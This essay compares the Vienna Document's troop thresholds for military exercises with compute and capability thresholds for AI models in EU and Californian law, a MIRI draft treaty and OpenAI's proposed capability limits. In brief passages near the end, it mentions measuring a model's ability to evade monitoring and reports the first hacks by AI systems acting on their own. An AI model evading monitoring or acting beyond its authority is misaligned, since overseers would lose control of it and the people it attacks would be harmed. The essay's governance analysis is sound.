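France proposed lower thresholds for notification and observation in 2010, according to SIPRI's *Conventional arms control and military*. Von Arx's *Recent Developments in the Field of Arms Control* (2012) reports that by July 2011 a proposal to lower the notification thresholds had 35 co-sponsors, a record for the Forum. Von Arx, who co-ordinated the talks on the Vienna Document, argues that the thresholds no longer match the units armies use. In 1986 a Soviet motor rifle division had 14,300 troops, so any exercise at full strength passed the notification threshold of 13,000. The comparable unit today is a brigade or task force of 3,000 to 5,000.

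If States had been required to invite observers to exercises of 5,000 or more troops, Russia would have had to invite them to Kavkaz 2016, for which it declared 12,500. Belarus would have had to admit observers to its part of Zapad 2017, where it declared 10,200 troops. But Russia declared only 2,500 troops on its own territory for Zapad 2017, so it could still have kept observers away from the part whose size was most in doubt.

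A lower threshold would also make it harder to lie about the size of an exercise. A state exercising 14,200 troops can avoid observers today by leaving about 1,200 of them out of its declaration. With a threshold of 5,000, it would have to leave out more than 9,200, and even a team of four inspectors might notice that many undeclared troops.

If the threshold were lowered, the host's easiest response would be to divide the exercise into smaller parts. The hypothetical force of 14,200 troops can avoid notification at the current threshold of 9,000 by splitting in two. At 5,000, it would need at least three parts and would have to break up its brigade of 6,200. That would be inconvenient, but Russia already describes its manoeuvres as sets of smaller drills. The drills in its July 2020 inspection were so small on average that many could have fallen below even a threshold of 3,000.

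Negotiators would also have to change the condition that troops form a division or at least two brigades. Otherwise a state could still exercise a single brigade of 5,000 without announcing it, however low the new troop threshold was.

Von Arx reports an objection that the thresholds proposed in 2010 would have required almost no extra notifications from Western States but many more from Russia, which helps to explain Russia's reluctance. The same thresholds would have applied to every State, but Russia has one large army while NATO has many smaller ones, and Russia was reorganising its army at the time.

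### Counting linked exercises together

Schaller (2018), in *Back to the Future*, proposes deleting the words "under a single operational command" wherever they limit the duties to announce and observe exercises. Without those words, Russia could not have argued in 2021 that only the 6,400 people training under one command counted. But the text would still refer to a single activity, so a host could continue to present one manoeuvre as two by giving each half a different name.

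Schaller also suggests covering exercises that a State holds in close coordination with at least two other States, even on different territories. This wording would not cover Zapad 2017, in which only Russia and Belarus took part.

Negotiators could avoid arguments about purpose with a rule that counts together all exercises within a fixed distance and period. The distance would have to be long, because the joint command that Kofman described in Zapad 2017 covered a front of 600 kilometres. The rule would also have to apply across borders, or Russia and Belarus could still have counted separately. A rule that broad might combine Poland's Dragon-17 with Sweden's Aurora 17, which took place in the same month on opposite sides of the Baltic Sea. To cover Kavkaz 2016, the rule would also have to add up troops who trained on different dates.

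A test of purpose would produce fewer mistakes of this kind, but the Forum has no neutral judge to apply it. A Lithuanian official may see a rehearsal for war in the same July drills that a Russian officer calls summer training. Schaller proposes a Special Representative for Risk Reduction, who could mediate and recommend a fact-finding mission but could not rule that two exercises are one. Moscow may object even to a mission. Oleg Shakirov of the PIR Center, a Russian expert who favours more openness, advises Russia to oppose in principle any independent mission that the State concerned cannot block (Shakirov (2019), in *The Future of the Vienna Document*).

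Instead of deleting "single operational command", negotiators could define it. The American reading, which depends on who gives the troops their missions, would work if negotiators added an upper limit to the level of command. Who gives the missions is a question of fact, so it is easier to answer fairly than a question about purpose, but other governments would also need a right to see the host's orders.

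Schaller proposes a more original solution that avoids having to decide which exercises belong together. Each State would receive a yearly budget for military activity, based on the forces it reports to the others and the size of its territory. In his example, a large State with 500,000 personnel gets three times that number, or 1.5 million. Each exercise uses part of the budget. A snap exercise, or one that runs in parallel with several others, counts as 1.25 times its number of troops, while a small exercise that the State voluntarily announces or opens to observers counts as 0.75 times. A State that exceeds its budget has to accept an extra inspection or other verification visit, and a second one if it exceeds the budget by more than half.

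Under this scheme, a State gains nothing by splitting an exercise. The force of 14,200 would use 14,200 of the budget as one exercise and 17,750 as a set of parallel ones. But the penalty is mild. A snap exercise of 150,000 troops would use 187,500, so a large State could hold eight a year before it owed anyone an extra visit. Schaller's numbers are only illustrative. The scheme also relies on each State's own figures for its budget and exercises, and Russia no longer sends the yearly data needed to set its budget.

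### Tightening the rules for snap exercises

The proposed package would have brought "alarm exercises" into the document, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Germany presents proposals to the OSCE on adjusting the Vienna Document* (2019). The current text already covers these exercises but gives other States no right to observe their first three days.

Cutting the exemption from 72 hours to 24 would let observers watch the last 46 hours of a 70-hour exercise. But invited States have three days to reply, so the timetable for invitations would have to be shorter too. The host could start with military attachés already in its capital, who can reach a training ground within a day. The exercise would still surprise the troops, because they would have left barracks before the first attaché arrived.

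The shorter exemption would have changed little for Russia's actual snap inspections, because most of the large ones lasted longer than the existing 72-hour limit and Russia still admitted no observers. It would matter more against a host state that plans its exercises to end just before the deadline.

A limit on the number of snap exercises would have been far more restrictive. Negotiators could set one by adding a sentence confirming that the existing ceilings apply to snap exercises, including the limit of one exercise above 40,000 troops in three years. Between February 2014 and September 2015, Russia held four snap exercises at least partly inside the zone, each with a public total of 65,000 or more troops. If each had more than 40,000 land troops in the zone under one command, Russia could have held only one of them, and only after forecasting it more than a year ahead.

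Such a limit would also restrict NATO's alerts. Schaller suggests a narrower limit that would apply to large snap exercises only in areas of military tension or close to a conflict. Shakirov thinks Russia should reject, on principle, proposals that would substantially restrict military activity.

Shakirov would rather leave the text as it is and have Russia be more open about its readiness checks and admit observers to one full exercise, ideally in return for similar steps by the West. He argues that preserving the document is in Russia's own interest because it makes NATO's activities more transparent to Moscow. The European Leadership Network adds that any invited observers must see full-scale activity, not short staged segments.

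The United States told the Forum in 2019 that voluntary measures "are almost certainly not going to be implemented by all, or equally". Russia's record supports that view. Its delegation said at the same meeting that it had voluntarily announced readiness checks many times, yet two years later it left NATO attachés out of the main event of Zapad 2021. A host state can take a voluntary step without consensus, but it can also stop whenever openness becomes inconvenient.

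### Counting sailors, airmen and other personnel

Schaller would extend the document to naval, special and paramilitary forces and to drones, and cover support and logistical troops more fully. Support troops already count towards the thresholds, so most of the additional troops counted would come from other forces, such as the interior ministry forces that exercised alongside Zapad 2013.

Russia itself has wanted to include navies. In 2010 it proposed that States exchange information on their naval forces, and von Arx notes that it had by then dropped its earlier demands for announcements and inspections. Shakirov still recommends a naval data exchange and visits to naval bases. Schaller thinks progress on such sensitive forces would require package deals between States with different worries.

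Ships are hard to verify. They can stay at sea for months, so a visit to their home port reveals little, and few navies would disclose exact positions or let inspectors on board. Schaller proposes flights over the Baltic and Black Seas under the Open Skies Treaty. That treaty lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, but Russia left it in 2021.

If declarations counted personnel from all services, they would be easier to compare with public totals. Uncounted sailors and airmen could no longer account for a gap like the one in Zapad 2021. The declared figure for Zapad 2017 would have stayed the same, because it already matched the public total.

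### Announcing the year's largest exercise

If every State had to announce its largest exercise of the year, whatever its size, there would be no threshold to stay below. The OSCE's decision of October 2012 is similar but much weaker, because the State chooses which exercise below the thresholds to announce and need not announce one in a year when it holds a notifiable exercise.

The decision grew out of a Russian proposal that Britain and Germany co-sponsored. It replaced a voluntary practice from 2005, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff had described as notification of a State's "largest military activity". The binding version omits the word "largest". The Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023) describes the 2012 measure as voluntary too, but the measure's text says that States "will provide" the notification. In its statement in the OSCE's *695th Plenary Meeting of the Forum*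 (2012), Albania welcomed the decision but at once reserved the right to judge what to report, and warned that there may be periods with no significant activity.

A binding duty on each State to announce its largest exercise of the year would have produced a Russian notification in 2017, though perhaps not for Zapad. A State that split an exercise into parts would have to announce only the largest part. The rule would be much stronger if it also required States to invite observers, because at least one Russian exercise west of the Urals would then have been open to them every year, however few troops Russia declared. The drawback is that small States would have to host foreign officers at exercises that raise no concern.

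### More inspections

None of the changes discussed so far addresses a host state that reports a false troop number. A new threshold, a better definition or a wider count would change what the host must declare, but other governments would still need someone on the ground to check the declaration against the troops present.

In 2010 the United States proposed higher inspection quotas and larger teams, and the 2019 package included modest increases in both. Larger teams could split in two and cover more ground in their 48 hours. Schaller also proposes giving inspectors more time when they cannot fly over the area by helicopter, and letting them carry digital cameras and satellite positioning devices.

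He would also tie the number of visits to the size of a State's territory and forces. In his example, a large State accepts ten visits a year, which other governments can use either as inspections or to check the yearly data. A State with many units now has to accept at most three inspections and fifteen data visits. The change could therefore lower the maximum total from eighteen to ten while allowing up to seven more inspections of exercises.

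Inspections would have been most useful during Zapad 2017. Sutyagin estimated that the Luzhsky range alone had more people than Russia had declared for all three of its ranges, so one inspection team there might have shown that the declaration was false. Other governments could have improved their chances of inspecting the exercise without amending the text, by agreeing to save one of the year's three inspections for September.

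Inspectors would have been less useful at Kavkaz 2016, where much of the dispute was about troops at other sites.

### The repairs tested on four exercises

The table shows whether each change to the text would have let other States observe an exercise or discover its true size. The snap exercise is hypothetical, and all its 150,000 troops are land forces under one command inside the zone. In the last column, a host has 14,200 troops but declares 12,900.

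| Repair | 70-hour snap exercise | Kavkaz 2016 | Zapad 2017 | False figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observers from 5,000 troops | No, still exempt | Yes, unless Russia declared smaller parts | In Belarus only | Yes, unless the host declares under 5,000 |
| Counting linked exercises together | No, already one exercise | Yes, if someone can rule that the parts belong together | Yes, if the ruling includes undeclared troops | No |
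| Defining "single operational command" | No | Only with proof of who gave the orders | Only with that proof and a true count | No |
| Activity budget | No, but it costs 187,500 | No, but splitting saves nothing | No, but splitting saves nothing | No |
| Exemption cut to 24 hours | Yes, for 46 hours | No | No | No |
| Ceilings applied to snap exercises | Banned unless forecast | No | No | No |
| Counting all services | No | Not on the declared figure | Not on the declared figure | No |
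| Announcing the largest exercise | No, notice is already due | No, notice was already due | Notice from Russia, no observers | No |
| More inspections | Partly, if a team arrives in time | At the inspected sites only | Yes, at the named ranges | Yes |
| Voluntary openness | If the host chooses | If Russia had chosen | If Russia had chosen | Unlikely |

The changes would have worked better in combination. A rule that joined the two declared halves of Zapad 2017 would still have left the exercise just short of the observation threshold. If the text had also required observers from 5,000 troops, both halves would have been open to observation on the declared figures alone, without anyone having to decide which of Russia's other drills belonged to the exercise. Russia could have responded by declaring even fewer troops, but more inspections would have made that riskier.

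Inspectors can establish how large an exercise is, but other governments have to decide how to respond. The European Leadership Network argues that those governments should treat non-compliance as a signal of political intent and attach clear consequences to it, which they have not always done.

### The cost to States that comply

Announcing more exercises takes little work because staffs already have the information, but hosting observers takes more. With an observation threshold of 5,000 troops, Norway might have had to invite up to 112 foreign officers, two of them Russian, to Joint Viking in 2015, where its army practised defending the county that borders Russia. If troops from all services counted towards the threshold, Sweden would also have had to invite observers to Aurora 17, and Poland to Iron Defender 2025.

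More inspections would require more inspectors and more funding. Slovakia told the Forum in 2019 that States had been cutting money and staff for the Vienna Document for several years. Slovakia takes part in inspections only as a member of international teams. Schaller suggests that States share teams, or that a State which accepts an extra inspection earn the right to carry out one of its own.

These burdens would be easier to justify if Russia shared them. It has stopped implementing even the current text, so for now a stricter one would mainly let Russian officers see more of other countries' exercises.

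## Compute and capability thresholds for AI compared with troop thresholds

The European Union and California also impose duties based on size, which they measure by the computation used to train an AI model. Above a set amount, the developer must notify a regulator or publish how it handles the model's risks. Legislators chose computation for much the same reason that diplomats chose troop numbers. Both can be counted, and nobody can directly measure in advance how dangerous a model or an exercise will be.

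Writers on AI governance usually take nuclear arms control as their model. Some writers on military AI have borrowed the general idea of confidence-building measures, but the Vienna Document's exercise thresholds are not an established reference in that literature. The comparison here is therefore new and rests only on the legal texts.

### Training compute and how developers count it

A developer trains a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts its training data well. Each adjustment takes many additions and multiplications of numbers with decimal places. Each of these calculations is a floating-point operation, and training compute is the total number of them. A slow computer that runs for a year can therefore use as much compute as a fast one that runs for a month.

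The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models describe two ways to estimate the total number of operations used in training. One starts from the model's design. For the usual kind of language model, the total is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ operations, or 1.2 × 10²⁵.

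The other method estimates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice and the training time. A developer with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieving 40% of that, could perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. It would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days and 10²⁶ in about 290.

Developers choose most of these figures before training begins, so they can forecast whether a model will cross a threshold, much as an army staff knows how many battalions it has called up. The Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error.

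### The laws in Europe and California, and a proposed treaty

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the law firm BCLP's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025), the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission under Article 52, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission's guidelines also use a much lower figure, 10²³ operations, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. Providers of general-purpose models without systemic risk have lighter duties, such as documentation.

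California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Large developers of such models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the law leaves companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies verify what they disclose. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

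Both laws let developers train models above the threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), instead proposes a ban. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) starts from the view that building superhuman AI with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. The draft treaty would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations and require States to monitor training between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would separately limit further training of an existing model to 10²³ operations. These figures are deliberately far below the compute used to train today's leading models.

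| | Vienna Document | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 9,000 troops for notice, 13,000 for observers | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²² for monitoring, 10²⁴ for a ban |
| One unit | A single activity under a single operational command | A model, including its provider's later training | A model, including later modifications | A model's total training, with a separate limit for later training |
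| Who has the duty | The host State | The provider, and some companies that modify a model | The developer, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | The States that join |
| Notice | 42 days before the start | Within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of knowing that the model will | None before training; a report by the time of release | Before training |
| Main exemption | Late notice for snap exercises | Models made only for scientific research | Fewer duties for smaller companies | Fields that the treaty body judges safe |
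| Action below the threshold | Questions and inspections | The Commission can designate a model | None under the threshold rules | Limits on dangerous research |

### What counts as one model

The Vienna Document measures each exercise separately, by the largest force in the field at any one time, while both AI laws add up computation over time. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the Californian count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training for a particular use), reinforcement learning (in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results) or other material modification. The EU count also includes computation used to generate artificial training data.

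This difference matters more than the choice of threshold. Gerasimov defended the figure for Kavkaz 2016 as the largest number involved at any one time. That defence would fail under a cumulative rule, which would count everyone who took part. The AI equivalent of his method would be to measure a training run by the number of chips in use on its busiest day, which neither law does.

Cumulative counting still requires a definition of what is being counted. The EU counts a model together with everything its provider later builds on the same large pre-training run, the first and usually longest stage of training. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that later development by the original provider, before or after release, never creates a new model. But a new pre-training run by that provider starts a new model and a new count. The law does not add two models together merely because one company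 made both, just as the Vienna Document does not add two exercises together merely because one ministry ordered both.

Neither law has an equivalent of "single operational command". Two stages of training are connected if both changed the same model, so a regulator does not have to find out who directed them. The developer's records should show which earlier version of the model each stage started from. Inspectors at a training ground have no comparable evidence that the soldiers they see belong to a larger manoeuvre.

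### Who has to count

The Vienna Document counts only land forces. The AI laws define computation by its use in training, so they do not exclude any type of it. They are harder to apply when several companies work on one model.

If companies develop a model together, the provider under EU law is usually the group's coordinator, and sometimes the group itself, according to the law firm Freshfields. A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider if its own additional computation exceeds a third of what the original model took. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a high threshold that most companies that fine-tune models will not reach.

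A company that modifies a model may not know how much computation the original developer used. Freshfields explains that the company then compares its own computation with a third of the legal threshold, which is 10²⁵ for systemic-risk models and 10²³ for others. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a company that becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model takes on all the duties for such models, including notification. For other models, its duties cover only the modification.

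A company that modifies an AI model counts only its own work on it, much as a visiting army under the Vienna Document counts only its own contingent. However, the host State must also count the visitors, whereas the model's original provider does not have to count another company's independent work on it.

California also sets a threshold based on the developer's revenue. The Vienna Document has no equivalent, such as an exemption for countries with small defence budgets. Every developer of a frontier model has some duties in California, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates, have to publish a risk framework. Legislators raised this figure from $100 million to meet objections to the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis. They also dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030. A small company that trains the same model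 as a large one therefore has to tell the public much less about it.

### When notice is due, and to whom

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that its model will cross it. Under the guidelines, providers are expected to estimate total training compute from their plans before the large pre-training run, so the notice may come months before the model reaches the threshold. The provider notifies only the Commission, which publishes a list of systemic-risk models that omits trade secrets. Under the Vienna Document, the host must notify every other participating State.

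SB 53 does not require developers to announce that they are about to train a model. They must publish the required report by the time they release the model, and large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. An outsider might therefore learn about a model only on the day it is released. The equivalent for a military exercise would be publishing the number of soldiers after they had reached the training ground.

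Neither law has a direct equivalent to the late notice that the Vienna Document allows for snap exercises. A developer that decides overnight to begin a very large training run gets no extra time. The European exemptions depend on purpose instead. The AI Act does not apply to models that developers make and use solely for scientific research, or to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A provider can also argue that a model presents no systemic risk despite being above 10²⁵, but it must first notify the Commission, which decides whether the argument is right.

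### What an authority can do below the threshold

The European threshold is only a presumption. Under Article 52, the Commission can designate a model trained with less compute as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities or reach are comparable. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge notes that the Commission has broad leeway in judging whether a model matches "the most advanced models", because the law leaves that standard open. The Commission can also amend the 10²⁵ figure by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the Parliament or the member states can block.

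California chose a firmer compute threshold. According to the Assembly's analysis, legislators excluded models below it and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust definitions by regulation. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the Legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

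That legislation may come soon. In November 2026 the state's Government Operations Agency recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and state power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It also recommended letting the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

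Under the Vienna Document, participating States can ask questions and request inspections below the threshold, but they can't require observers at an exercise of 8,000 troops because it looks dangerous. The European Commission can make the equivalent decision about an AI model below the compute threshold, though it has to justify the decision, and the provider can ask for a reassessment or go to court.

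### Three linked training runs

Suppose a developer trains a model in three stages. Pre-training uses 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and reinforcement learning uses another 3 × 10²⁴. Six months after release, the developer uses 4 × 10²⁴ more to improve the same model.

| Stage | Operations | Running total | Above the EU threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ | No |
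| Later improvement | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

No single stage reaches 10²⁵, but the total does, so the provider must notify the Commission. If it planned all three stages from the start, it knew then that the model would cross the threshold, and the two weeks run from that point. If it decided on the third stage only after release, the two weeks run from when it knew that stage would take the model over the threshold.

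The same model would create no duties under California's SB 53, because its total training compute is about an eighth of the law's 10²⁶ threshold. The first stage alone would use six times the limit in the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose.

The result changes if another company carries out the third stage. That company's 4 × 10²⁴ operations are 44% of the original 9 × 10²⁴, which is more than a third, so the company becomes the provider of a new model. The original developer's total stays at 9 × 10²⁴.

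A rule written like paragraph 40 of the Vienna Document would have applied to each stage separately and required no announcement. Under cumulative counting, the host in the earlier example would have had to announce its exercise even if it had divided its 14,200 troops in two, provided both forces belonged to the same exercise. The main difficulty would still have been showing that they did.

### Limits set by capability

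A compute threshold measures what goes into a model. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies instead agree on limits to how capable their models become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Under the proposal, the limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and the first would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

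They suggest measuring perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the idea a week earlier, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Researchers often report the same result as pre-training loss, the logarithm of perplexity. Lower figures are better on both scales, so a model crosses a limit by falling below it.

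Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the rival developer Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures. He called loss an excellent research tool but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The first problem with a limit on loss is that it ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the examples from Anthropic's reply. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

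His second objection is that a developer could easily game the measure by making the loss figure worse without weakening the model. This is more like a false declaration than like splitting, because the model stays whole while its reported size shrinks. It may also be harder to expose than a false troop declaration. Inspectors can in principle count soldiers and compare the result with the declaration, but a poor loss score could be measured correctly and still understate the model's strength.

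The third objection is that companies would respond by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit would not cover. Kaplan considers this kind of training riskier and more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Armies could respond similarly to the narrow definition of land forces, by doing more of their training with forces it excludes.

He would also measure the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how far it speeds up AI research. This would make a limit harder to game, since a developer would have to lower several results at once. But somebody has to run the tests and decide which result counts. Altman and Brockman did not say who would check compliance, where the first limit should be, or what would happen to a company that broke it. A voluntary agreement among rivals, with no inspector, would be weaker than the Vienna Document,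 which lets its members inspect one another.

### Whether developers have stayed below a line on purpose

There is no well-known case of a developer splitting or shrinking a training run to avoid a legal duty. The laws are very new, and developers rarely publish exact compute figures, so outsiders could not easily compile a table like the one showing Russia's western exercises bunching below 13,000 troops.

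Anthropic stated in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that had pushed the frontier of capabilities, used no more than 10²⁶ operations. At first sight this could look like bunching, because 10²⁶ is exactly California's threshold. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes reinforcement learning. Another forum member replied that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more.

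But Anthropic added that many of the models had used considerably less, and a company trying to stay just under a threshold would usually use more. Computation is expensive, and that is enough reason to use less of it. A company that sells in Europe would also gain little by staying below 10²⁶, because duties there start at a tenth of that amount. The figures do show that a model can be among the most capable in the world without being a frontier model under SB 53.

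AI chips offer a clearer example of a company designing around a threshold. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of powerful chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia, the leading maker, then legally sold a version in China that exchanged data at 400. A year later American officials rewrote the rule so that it no longer depended on that speed, which they could do without China's or Nvidia's consent.

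### Where the comparison fails

The biggest difference is that companies are subject to a government and States are not. The Commission can demand documents, test a model and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's Attorney General can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains. A company can lobby against a stricter law but can't veto it, whereas Russia's veto let it block every change to the Vienna Document. A company also risks a fine if it dismisses a regulator's question as politically motivated.

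Penalties only help if the law covers what went wrong. A threshold can bring in the right developers and still leave out an important event if the duties attached to it are too narrow. SB 53 is aimed at companies like OpenAI, but according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), it did not cover the first hacks by AI systems acting on their own, one of which involved OpenAI.

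Evidence of a training run also lasts longer than evidence of an exercise. Inspectors have to count soldiers before they go home, whereas a regulator can request contracts for chips and data centres, electricity bills and training logs months later. Employees know what they trained, and SB 53 protects those who report certain risks or violations. But a training run is harder to recognise from outside. A satellite can photograph a tank column, while a data centre looks much the same from above whether its chips are training a new model or running existing ones for customers. The AI rules therefore depend heavily on access to company records, and a foreign government can't compel that access as a domestic regulator can.

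A fixed compute threshold also becomes a less accurate guide to capability as training methods improve. Epoch AI, a research institute, describes how better software lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute. If the compute needed halved every year, developers could match a model that took 10²⁶ operations with only 10²⁵ after about three years and four months. The older model would be above California's threshold and the newer one far below it, although they could do the same things.

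The troop thresholds have also become outdated as armies have changed, but this took decades. A new training method can quickly make AI models below a compute threshold more capable, but it would not make a battalion as strong as a division. An AI threshold could therefore become outdated before legislators have finished reviewing it, which is an argument for the Commission's power to designate models below its threshold.

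Efficiency is an even greater problem for a treaty that relies on monitoring large groups of chips. The LessWrong post raises the concern that unmonitored computers may soon be enough to train dangerous models, or may be already. Scher and colleagues partly anticipate this by setting their limits low, allowing later changes, and restricting dangerous research as well as training. Their treaty, like the Vienna Document, would have to work without a government above its members, so it is a closer comparison than either law. It would depend on the United States and China admitting verifiers whom both have reasons to keep out.
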